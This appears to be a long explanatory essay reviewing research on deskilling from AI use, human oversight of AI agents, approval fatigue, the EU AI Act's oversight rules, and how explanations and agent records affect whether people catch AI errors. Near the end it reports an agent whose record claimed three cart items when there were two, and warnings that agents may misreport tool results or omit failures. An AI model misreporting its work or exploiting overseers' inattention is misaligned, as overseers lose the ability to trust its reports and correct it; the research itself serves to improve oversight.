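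Staged access is meant to prevent never-skilling. Tsim and colleagues found no direct evidence of never-skilling among trainee doctors, so the case for staged access rests on the experiments with pupils and programmers. A tutor that gives hints, like the one in the Turkish experiment, may be a useful middle stage between no AI and full access. Staged access does little to stop people from losing the skill later. The Boeing 747 pilots had all learned to fly by hand, but they still had trouble navigating.

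Enforcement is another weakness. In a survey that Tsim and colleagues cite, 85.5% of trainee doctors already used AI, and hospitals can't easily control what is on a trainee's phone.

### Rotation, simulators and tests

With rotation, people take turns doing the work and supervising the AI. An engineer might write software without AI every fourth week and review the AI's code in the other three. This protects the skill and reminds reviewers how programs go wrong, but work is slower during the unaided week and handovers take time. Changing roles also isn't enough by itself. Airline pilots commonly alternate between flying and monitoring, but the pilot assigned to fly may have the autopilot on for most of the trip.

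Simulators are best for emergencies that are too rare or dangerous to practise during real work. They were the most popular measure among the lung specialists, 86% of whom considered them important for keeping up skills. Marchi and Corbetta also say that studies in surgery support simulator training where doctors see few real cases. Their survey measured only specialists' opinions, and most of the specialists had hardly used AI in their procedures yet. Simulators cost money and take people away from work, and designers can include only the failures they have thought of.

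What people practise in the simulator matters too. The 747 pilots had kept most of their manual control skills, so an hour of hand-flying would have helped them less than an hour of navigating without a moving map. For some skills, AI makes simulation very cheap. Desai asked ChatGPT to play the mother of a sick child, gave her bad news, and had ChatGPT grade each step of the conversation against a standard method.

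Periodic tests of unaided performance do little to preserve skill directly, but they show who is losing it. Ophthalmology Times' *Using medical AI as ‘autopilot’ risks deskilling of clinicians* (2026) reports that specialists from University College London, Moorfields Eye Hospital and Lufthansa recommend both a minimum amount of unaided practice and monitoring to catch overreliance early.

Ordinary results are a poor test of an individual doctor's skill. If a doctor normally finds adenomas in 28% of patients, the rate over 100 unaided colonoscopies can differ from that by about nine percentage points in either direction through chance alone. A fall as large as the one in the Polish study could easily go unnoticed. Recorded cases with known answers would be a better test, because every doctor could review the same ones and most could contain something to find.

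### Entry-level work as training

These measures assume that an employer has beginners to train. Beginners usually start with simple tasks, such as fixing small bugs or drafting routine memos, and these are often the easiest to automate. A junior who writes a memo with AI may also learn less than one who writes it alone, but Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) points out that the two memos can look identical. A firm that judges juniors only by their memos won't notice the difference in skill until years later, when it needs someone who can spot a flawed argument.

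Firms have already started to hire fewer beginners in some fields. Catrinescu cites American payroll data on people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. In June 2026 their employment was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations since November 2022. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Brookings cites a study of 280,000 firms by Hosseini and Lichtinger. Firms that adopted generative AI sharply cut junior hiring compared with other firms, while their senior employment barely changed.

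AI may not be the main cause of weak youth employment everywhere. The European Central Bank attributes it in the euro area mostly to a slower economy, and the OECD considers the role of language models limited. Some firms are also hiring more junior staff. IBM said it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States in 2026, partly to secure future senior staff, and that the jobs would involve less coding and more customer contact. None of these figures measure how much the juniors who are hired learn.

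Catrinescu has built a model, revised in October 2026, of what could happen to the supply of experts. It extends Caosun and Aral's model to a firm with juniors and seniors. AI fully covers a share *c* of the firm's tasks, and juniors become seniors only through unaided practice on the rest. Compared with 2022, the firm produces new seniors at a rate of

(*n*/*n*₀) × (1 − *u*) × (1 − *c*)/(1 − *c*₀),

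where *n* is the number of juniors, *u* is how intensively they use AI, and *n*₀ and *c*₀ are the values in 2022. In the main scenario, the result for 2035 is about

0.96 × 0.43 × 0.87 ≈ 0.36.

The firm would then produce new seniors at roughly a third of the old rate, mostly because juniors delegate so much.

Catrinescu's remedy is to give juniors a fifth of the work that AI doesn't cover and have them do it unaided.

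| | 2022 | 2035, no remedy | 2035, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of producing seniors | 1 | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| Average skill of juniors (seniors = 1) | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Years of unaided practice to make an average junior a senior | 4.9 | 9.0 | 8.3 |
| Work lost for lack of skill | 0% | 1.5% | 4.1% |

For a team that had ten seniors and fourteen juniors in 2022, Catrinescu values the work lost under the remedy at €76,000 a year. Without the remedy, the team would still lose €26,000 of work a year, but its wage bill would be about €60,000 lower, so the remedy costs about €110,000 a year, or 8% of the wage bill. The benefit comes much later. By 2050, the team loses 9.1% of its work without the remedy and 4.7% with it. The delay helps explain why a manager who thinks three years ahead would not choose the remedy.

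These figures illustrate the trade-off but aren't suitable for budgeting. Catrinescu assumed many of the inputs, including that AI covered half of the firm's tasks in 2022 and will cover only 57% in 2035. That growth looks far too slow, given what agents can already do. In a scenario with much stronger AI, juniors delegate everything, the firm produces no new seniors, and the remedy raises the rate only to 0.31. On the other hand, the model leaves out learning while using AI, although the customer-support workers seem to have learned that way. Catrinescu treats this as an open question.

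### Assigning tasks for the sake of learning

An employer that does have juniors must still decide which tasks to give them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, February 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, describes how AI agents could assign work to each other and to people. Such a system would normally choose whoever is best suited to a task, but the paper suggests that it should occasionally give people tasks that would otherwise go to an AI, purely to maintain their skills.

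The system would track each junior's progress and pick tasks just beyond what they can do alone. Suppose a junior engineer can reliably fix errors within one file. The system might assign an error that involves three files, with an AI pointing out which ones to look at. After a few successes, the AI would stop giving that hint. Tomašev and colleagues prefer this to having juniors watch an AI work, presumably because juniors make no decisions while watching.

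The learning-to-defer rule could include this idea by adding a bonus for practice to the person's chance of being right. If the AI would be right 90% of the time and the trainee 75%, a bonus of 20 points would send the case to the trainee. The bonus would have to be small for tasks the trainee has mastered and for those that are still much too hard. This is an illustration, not a formula from the paper. Because the trainee would get some cases that the AI is more likely to get right, somebody would have to check the trainee's answer before anyone acted on it.

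Tomašev and colleagues haven't tested this proposal, but part of it exists. Desai says two trainees at the Philadelphia hospital used its electronic records to find which kinds of cases each young doctor had seen. A hospital could use such a list to send a doctor who has never treated a diabetic emergency to the next one. But the list doesn't measure skill, since a doctor who handled every case with AI may have learned little.

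### Worse service and reluctant workers

Patients and customers have good reason to object if they get worse service so that somebody else can practise. When the work isn't urgent, an AI or a senior colleague can check it before it reaches the patient or customer. Keren and his co-authors also propose an AI "guardian angel" that stays in the background while the doctor works and might point out that nobody has ordered a follow-up blood test. But people may try less hard if they know something will catch their mistakes.

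Practising at quiet times also reduces the risk, but a pilot who flies by hand only in calm weather gets little preparation for a storm. Simulators or difficult recorded cases have to provide that preparation.

Workers may object too. An engineer who must spend a day on a task an agent could finish in ten minutes may find it pointless, especially if the manager still counts finished features. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people can feel micromanaged when an algorithm assigns their work. Employers can lower output targets during practice. They can also let people choose when to practice, as the FAA does with captains, though the least confident may then put it off. Some workers will want the practice, like Bainbridge's operators who preferred to run their plant by hand.

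### Which skills to keep

Sometimes the workers will be right that a skill isn't worth keeping. A rough test is to practise a skill if

*N* × *d* × *L* > the yearly cost of practice,

where *N* is how many times a year people need the skill, *d* is how much more often they fail if they haven't practised, and *L* is the cost of each failure. The value of *d* depends on how quickly the skill fades and on whether people would have time to relearn it.

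Suppose a doctor does 500 colonoscopies a year with software that is unavailable 1% of the time, and lack of practice lowers the doctor's unaided detection rate by six percentage points, as in the Polish study. In the five examinations without the software, the doctor would miss adenomas in an extra 5 × 0.06 = 0.3 patients a year. If the doctor instead kept the skill by doing every fifth examination without AI, and the software would have raised detection by five points, the doctor would miss adenomas in an extra 100 × 0.05 = 5 patients a year. The practice would therefore do much more harm than it prevents.

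Practising without the software would, however, be justified if losing skill also lowered a doctor's adenoma detection rate with the software on, even by only about one percentage point. Nobody knows whether such a drop occurs, but it would be worth finding out before a hospital introduces AI-free days. Practising on recorded examinations would avoid the problem, because no patient would go without the software.

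The count should therefore include the times when people use their skill to judge what the AI produces, as well as the times when the AI breaks down. Desai gives the example of childhood asthma, which is easy to recognise. It is harder to notice when a child who seems to have asthma has something else, and doctors learn to do that by seeing many children who do have asthma. This skill passes the test even if the AI never goes offline.

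Working out a vaccination schedule probably fails the test, because a doctor can look it up and correct a mistake at the next visit. Writing prescriptions on paper is a less clear case. Desai says young doctors have never done it and hospitals now have to teach it for computer outages, but a short lesson and a printed form may be enough. Manual flying clearly passes. Pilots seldom need it in an emergency, but when they do, they can't stop to relearn it, and a failure may kill everyone on board.

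Surgeons sometimes have to switch from keyhole to open surgery partway through an operation. Tsim and colleagues therefore seem to overstate their case when they say that nobody needed the old skill because surgeons who trained after keyhole surgery became standard never had to learn to operate without it. But not every surgeon has to be equally good at open surgery. A hospital can maintain a rarely used skill in a few people who practise it often, as long as one of them can always reach the operating theatre in time.

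## Oversight: what a person needs in order to notice that something is wrong

People who have kept their skills can use them only if they notice that something has gone wrong. *Oversight* means watching an AI system and being able to notice trouble and act on it. A person can watch a failing system for hours and see nothing unusual, yet organisations often treat oversight as a matter of appointing someone.

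### Four conditions

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines effective oversight by its main purpose, which it takes to be reducing risk. Under this definition, overseers are effective if and only if they meet four conditions. They need *causal power*, the ability to change what the system does or what happens as a result. They need *epistemic access*, enough knowledge to recognise a risk and see how to avert it. They need *self-control*, the ability to choose an action and carry it out. They also need *fitting intentions*, meaning they want to do the job properly.

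An admissions officer who oversees an AI system that ranks university applicants has no causal power if the university sends out offers before she sees the ranking, or if the admissions committee never reads her objections. She lacks epistemic access if she sees only the final list and not the applications, or if nobody has told her that the system handles foreign qualifications badly. She may lack self-control at the end of a ten-hour day, because she can no longer concentrate. Sterz and colleagues give the example of watching a fleet of driverless vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind would wander.

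The officer's intentions would be unfitting if she were racist and overrode the system whenever it ranked applicants of colour highly. Conflicting duties are probably a more common problem. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who has to prevent unfair hiring but also invite only the best candidates to interview. If the only way to correct unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper, the manager can't do both. Similarly, someone who has to write a report after every override may let a doubtful result stand.

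Strength on one condition doesn't make up for weakness on another. A stop button is no use to someone who hasn't noticed the problem, and training is no use to someone without the authority to act. Weakness on one condition may even spread. In the experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers who had no meaningful choice felt less connected to a drone crash and also felt that they knew less. (The finding concerns how people felt, so they may have known just as much.)

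The definition is hard to dispute, partly because it requires "sufficient" power and knowledge without saying how much. Sterz and colleagues defend this vagueness, because someone overseeing a factory robot needs a stop button, while someone overseeing an admissions tool may need only a way to disregard its ranking. That's fair, but the university still has to find out for itself whether its officer knows enough.

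### Why a reliable system is hard to watch

The operators Bainbridge described could not closely watch a display on which little happened for much more than half an hour. Later research found that people also watch less closely when they have other work to do and the automation seems dependable.

In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published a classic experiment on how well people notice the failures of an automatic system. Volunteers used a flight simulator for four half-hour sessions, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automatic system dealt with engine malfunctions. The system missed some malfunctions, and the volunteers had to catch those. The system's reliability stayed at either 88% or 56% throughout for some volunteers, and switched between these two levels every ten minutes for others. Volunteers with the changing system caught 82% of the malfunctions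 it missed, while those with the constant one caught only 33%. When watching the engine was their only task, people did very well whether the system's reliability changed or not. The volunteers who missed malfunctions while doing several tasks were therefore able to see them, but had moved their attention to the tasks that seemed to need it.

Skipping checks on an AI system's work is often sensible. If the system makes one mistake in 200 actions and each action takes two minutes to check, the overseer would have to work for almost seven hours to find one mistake. People who skip a check usually suffer no harm, so they learn to skip it again. Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey called this "learned carelessness", and it often leads to automation bias.

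Even people who look at the evidence can misjudge it, because an AI's suggestion anchors their judgment. A judge who first sees a high risk score for a defendant tends to notice the facts that fit the score. Committing to an answer before seeing the suggestion, as in the exercise for trainee doctors, partly counters this, though people tend to be less fond of systems that require it.

Overseers also lose track of the situation, as the airline pilots did without a moving map. Psychologists use the term "situation awareness" for perceiving what is going on and understanding what it means. People build this understanding as they do the work, so someone who only watches has to reconstruct it when trouble starts.

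### Agents and approval fatigue

AI agents make it harder to notice that something is wrong. A coding agent might read dozens of files, run commands, change its plan and edit the program, while describing each step faster than anyone can read. An engineer who has to approve the fortieth step needs to know what happened in the previous thirty-nine.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the current design of agents makes good oversight unlikely. Developers can't test every sequence of actions in advance, so they have the agent ask the user for permission as it works. The user wants to finish a task but also has to judge whether each step is correct and safe. After approving many harmless requests, users stop paying attention to what they are approving, a problem known as *approval fatigue*. The paper also cites research on experienced developers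 who took shortcuts when overseeing agents. They treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Attention fades within a session, and over months, people who approve work instead of doing it lose the skill to judge it. They also describe a possible feedback loop, in which a company trains its next model on users' approvals. If tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, the training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which make careful review even less likely.

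The phrase is too sweeping. Much of the evidence for lasting harm comes from people who used AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, rather than from people who supervised agents. The customer-support workers judged AI suggestions all day and apparently got better at their job. But they got quick feedback, which an engineer who approves an agent's commands usually doesn't. Decades of research support the claim about fading attention, while the feedback loop is still a hypothesis.

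### What people missed when a coding agent seemed to succeed

For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times they accepted its work without checking it properly. Several noticed only afterwards that they had done this. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

The researchers then had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a visible defect, which made the automatic checks fail. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which the checks didn't catch. Participants' code had to pass these checks before they could hand it in, but they were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run their own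 tests, or question the agent.

In one task, the code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example again might not reveal the error, but a test with one charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants fixed the silent defect in only 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far they got.

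| Step reached | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory checks | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(They fixed two more defects without going through these steps.)

Nearly everyone did some extra checking, so laziness doesn't explain the failures well. The largest group of failures came from generic checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. In five tasks, people had evidence of the defect on the screen but didn't realise what it meant. In terms of the four conditions, most of these people had the power to fix the code and were trying to check it, but lacked epistemic access.

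Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to fix the defect, so an employer can't find weak oversight by asking overseers how sure they are. Eye movements and heart rate weren't reliable signs either. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, but some of the extra time presumably went into the repair.

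Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. If this pattern holds more widely, programming skill matters more than experience with agents when overseeing a coding agent.

A visible failure may make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This is weak evidence, because the second figure comes from six people. Overall, participants did about equally well on silent defects before and after seeing a visible failure.

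The tasks were short, the stakes were low, and the researchers had planted the defects. The share of silent defects that people fixed ranged from 8% in one task to 75% in another, so the average is a poor guide to any particular job. Professional engineers who know their own software might do better. But two-thirds of the agent's solutions were wrong, which should have made participants more suspicious than they would be of a good agent in 2026.

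### Remedies for developers and employers

Mitchell and colleagues want agent developers to make users think at important moments. An agent could ask users for their own view before giving its recommendation, or ask what assumption their approval rests on. It could also offer several options instead of one to accept or reject. Other proposals reduce the number of decisions users have to make. Developers can define what an agent may do without permission, let software check whatever needs no human judgment, and group related changes so that the user reviews them together.

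These two kinds of remedy can work against each other, because every extra question is another thing to click through. A sensible compromise would be to let the agent carry out easily reversible steps alone and save the demanding questions for the few steps that could do serious harm, such as deleting a customer database.

Employers have to deal with the rest. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, shared shifts for long tasks, and regular work without AI. They would also avoid assigning oversight to anyone who benefits when the output is approved, and remove productivity targets that punish careful review. An engineer who has to approve fifty changes a day will not spend an hour on one of them, however well the software displays it.

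Employers can also measure oversight. A warning sign would be a reviewer who spends no longer on complicated changes than on simple ones, or who asks for less and less evidence. More directly, employers can plant known errors and count how many the overseer catches, much as airports insert fake images of weapons into baggage scans. A small test gives only a rough estimate, so someone who catches 12 of 20 planted errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 40% to 80%. Somebody also has to remove any planted errors the overseer misses before the work goes out. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could misuse such data for surveillance, and that people may start working towards the measure instead of overseeing well.

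Most of these remedies still need testing with agents, but *Looks Fine to Me* gives some support to planting errors and telling people what they missed. After the first three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had failed. They then fixed 51% of the silent defects in the second round, up from 28% in the first. Their checks were better aimed, though no more frequent. Practice could explain part of this gain, and the study had no group that went without feedback.

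It also gives some support to an objection that Mitchell and colleagues discuss, that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for people to evaluate, while an agent acts, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. The second point seems stronger, since a reviewer who has learned one model's typical mistakes may have to start again with the next.

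### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act contains the best-known legal duty of oversight. The duty covers "high-risk" systems, including many that rank applicants for jobs or university places and many that are part of medical devices. An ordinary coding agent usually wouldn't be covered.

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the rule for the companies that supply such systems. They must design them so that people can oversee them effectively, and must enable the overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

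- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe stop

For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

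The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the duties of organisations that use high-risk AI systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep any logs they control for at least six months, and tell workers before using the system in the workplace. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk of the kind the law defines, they must inform the supplier and the authorities and suspend its use.

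Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The articles will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as the one that ranks university applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

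The two articles cover power and knowledge fairly well. Sterz and colleagues note that the articles contain little about intentions, and that Article 14 mentions automation bias but not exhaustion or other biases. Being aware of a weakness may not help much anyway. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* knew that the automatic checks were incomplete but still missed most of the silent defects. Neither article limits how many cases one person may oversee or requires anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch.

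### Can oversight rules make things worse?

Green (2021) examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argued that people can't do the oversight the policies ask for, and that the policies therefore make faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable. An agency can answer its critics by saying that an official reviews every decision, even if the official has no realistic chance of spotting a bad one. The review requirement then does harm, because without it the agency might have had to fix the algorithm or give it up.

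Green would require the agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review and approve the plan through a democratic process. Walter (2023), a policy brief on the draft AI Act, similarly recommends relying on human monitors only where they are proven to prevent harm.

Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed and that people do sometimes catch a machine's errors. In one of the studies they cite, staff on an American child-welfare hotline were less likely to follow risk scores that a technical fault had distorted. The staff had also heard the calls and could look up the families' records, so they could judge the case without the score. This suggests that oversight can work where overseers have their own evidence, a much narrower claim than those in most oversight policies.

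*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) offers a legal reply. A clerk who has to sign every decision is part of the process but may not oversee anything, while someone who watches the whole process and can step in may protect people better. Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, so a signature alone doesn't satisfy it. This is a good answer to the charge that the law requires only a human presence, but it doesn't fully answer Green, because an organisation could still comply on paper if nobody tests whether its overseers are effective.

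Green's demand for evidence is compatible with the four conditions, and planting errors is one way to meet it. Suppose a benefits agency's AI wrongly refuses ten of every 1,000 claims, and tests show that the overseers catch four of the ten. The overseers are worth having, but the agency would have to defend the other six refusals, and could no longer do so by pointing out that a person reviews every claim.

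## Explanation and inspection: understanding and checking what the AI did

An official who reviews a benefit claim that an AI has refused can learn about the decision in two ways. The AI may supply an *explanation*, which is information about why it produced an output, such as "the applicant's savings exceed the limit". The official can also do an *inspection*, which means checking the output, or the record of what the system did, against evidence such as the applicant's bank statements. Inspection takes longer than the few seconds needed to read an explanation, but it doesn't depend on the AI being right.

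Explanation and inspection can work well together. An official who knows that the refusal rests on savings can go straight to the statements and skip the rest of the file. But a sensible explanation may seem like enough, and the official may confirm the refusal without opening anything.

### Why explanations persuade

Researchers long hoped that explanations would help people tell good AI advice from bad, and in early experiments people did make better decisions when they saw reasons for the AI's advice. But *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2020) pointed out that the AI in those experiments was much better at the task than the people were. In one experiment, people estimating house prices were off by an average of $331,000 on their own and $232,000 with the AI's help, while the AI alone was off by $200,000. Anything that makes people agree more with a better adviser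 will improve their results, whether or not they understand the advice.

Bansal and colleagues therefore used AI that was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school entrance exam. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the most telling words, and for the logic questions it gave a short argument. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88%. Explanations brought no significant gain on the other two tasks either.

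The average combined two opposite effects, because on the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because the AI's mistakes there were easy to spot. Better explanations didn't solve the problem, since highlights a researcher chose by hand did no better than those from software.

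This is probably because such an explanation presents whatever evidence supports the answer, and most wrong answers have some. For example, a hostile review may open with a compliment, and if the software highlights it, a reader in a hurry may never get to the complaints.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried to make people think harder about an AI's advice. Their 199 participants looked at photos of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time and gave reasons for the substitutes it suggested. Some participants saw the advice and reasons immediately. For others, the researchers used what psychologists call *cognitive forcing*, making them choose for themselves first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the advice.

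| | No AI | Advice and explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The hurdles helped people resist bad advice, but when the AI was wrong, these people still did much worse than people who had no AI. Their overall score barely changed, so they must have lost about as much on the questions where the AI was right as they gained on the ones where it was wrong. Every group that saw the AI's advice also saw an explanation, so the experiment can't be evidence against explanations, although it is sometimes cited that way.

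### Explanations that make checking cheaper

People may still accept an AI's answer without checking it if checking its explanation takes as much effort as doing the task. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments that tested this idea. The 731 participants had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted route, which ran through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

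The highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit in small and medium mazes, but it helped in the largest ones, which were 50 squares by 50. Solving a maze that size takes a lot of work, while following a coloured line to see whether it crosses a wall is fairly easy. Giving the same route in words ("left, up, right") was no better than giving no explanation. When the line changed colour after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong exit, though only 15 people saw that version. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

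Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. A maze is an ideal case because a route is hard to find but easy to check. If an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can also confirm the answer quickly. By contrast, highlighted words in a film review don't establish whether the critic liked the film, and a list of the factors behind a prediction that a prisoner will reoffend can't show whether the prisoner will.

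If answers are easy to check, even a bad AI is useful. In an example from Fok and Weld, a person who is right 80% of the time works with an AI that is right only 10% of the time, but she can always tell when it is. She accepts those answers and works out the rest herself, so her accuracy is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82.

Now suppose the AI is right 90% of the time but she can't check its answers. Her best policy is to accept all of them, which gives an accuracy of 0.90 and leaves her with nothing to do. This is higher than before, but she no longer protects against the AI's mistakes.

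On this view, an explanation doesn't have to describe how the system reached its answer. For a single decision, a made-up justification that leads the reader to solid proof is more useful than a perfectly accurate list of the model's internal weights. Developers, however, will want to know if a program that diagnoses lung cancer relies on a mark outside the lung, even if the diagnosis was correct.

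To support their claim, Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments. In the five where people could use the explanation to verify the AI's answer, people with AI did better than either people or AI alone. In the other 24, explanations never clearly produced such a gain. This split is somewhat suspect because Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as verifiable, presumably knowing how each experiment had turned out. The maze experiments are better evidence because Vasconcelos and colleagues set how much effort checking took and then measured what people did.

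Some checks are also conclusive only if they come out one way. A line through a wall proves that the route is impossible, but the exit might still be the right one. In the benefits case, the official could confirm from the bank statements that the applicant has too much in savings and still make the wrong decision, because the AI overlooked an exemption for people who are saving for a wheelchair.

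### Explanations from language models

The explanations in most of these experiments were highlights or lists of factors. Language models usually add a fluent paragraph of reasons even when no one asks for them, and two recent experiments tested the effects of this.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions each, along with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. The answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) had 125 people judge an AI's answers, again half of them wrong, to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that few participants could solve. One group saw only the answers. Another also saw the *reasoning trace*, the text a model produces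 while working towards an answer. Others saw the answers with a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

| Study | Shown with the AI's answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| | Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| | Sources | 73% | 68% |
| | Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |
| Palod and colleagues | Nothing | 60% | 54% |
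| | Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| | Reasoning trace | 75% | 54% |
| | Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% |
| | Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

(People in the first study accepted wrong answers so often because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong.)

In the study by Kim and colleagues, explanations again raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Sources worked better, which fits Fok and Weld's claim, since a link gives people a way to check the answer. Sources helped even though people clicked a link only about a quarter of the time. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of their benefit for wrong answers.

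People were also less likely to accept a wrong answer if its explanation contradicted itself. In one explanation, the AI claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million out of about 430 million. Readers could catch the contradiction with simple arithmetic, because 213 million is only about half of 430 million.

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the reasoning trace accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that traces persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of both. Showing arguments for and against gave the lowest acceptance of wrong answers, which is promising, but each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so a drop from 54% to 47% could easily be chance. In a similar earlier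 study, Bansal and colleagues highlighted evidence for two possible answers and found no significant gain in accuracy.

Participants rated the one-sided argument the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written it afterwards. They rated the actual reasoning trace the least helpful. Users' ratings are therefore a poor measure of whether an explanation helped them understand.

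A reasoning trace isn't a reliable proof of the answer either. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports on models that researchers trained on school mathematics so that software could check every written step. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid trace. The models may still have done useful reasoning internally, which the experiment didn't measure. A bad step shows that the written argument fails, but the reader still has to check the answer separately. Long traces are also hard to check. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people looking for mistakes in them complained of repetition and sudden jumps, and turned to web searches or their own knowledge instead.

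### Records of what an agent did

When an AI agent has taken dozens of steps, the user has to check both the result and how the agent reached it. Most agents keep a record for this purpose, with the plan, a description of each action and often screenshots. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how well people find errors in such records. They ran three studies with a web-browsing agent and 12 participants each, all employees of a large technology company.

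In the first study, people gave the agent several tasks and could watch it work or read the record afterwards. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Of 12 completed attempts, 10 were wrong, most often because the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. People noticed the estimate in three of the six attempts where this happened, but none of those three arrived at the right answer.

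In another task, according to the record, the agent had put three items in a shopping cart. The participant believed this, but the cart held only two. An agent's description of its own actions is another explanation, and the evidence of what this agent had done was in the cart. Mitchell and colleagues warn that agents may also misreport what a tool returned or leave failures out of their reports.

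The second study compared three ways to shorten the record: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a "specification" that listed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. When the result was wrong, people judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. This comparison is only rough because each design came with different tasks. People took the longest with the specification. Those who accepted a wrong result often said that the process had looked reasonable, but a flowchart, for example, can show that the agent visited the right page without showing whether it read the right number.

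For the third study, the researchers built the specification into the full record, so clicking a requirement took the user to the matching text and screenshot. Each participant judged four results with this design and four with the ordinary record. Half the results were wrong. The counts in the first two rows are calculated from the published averages.

| | Ordinary record | New design |
|---|---|---|
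| Wrong results recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right results accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time per result | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when people recognised an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new design made people a little faster and more confident, but they caught the same number of errors as before. The extra confidence is a problem because someone who feels sure will approve a result that they might otherwise have asked a colleague about. The design put a green tick next to each requirement that the agent had met according to the record, even if the record was wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these ticks contributed to the false confidence.

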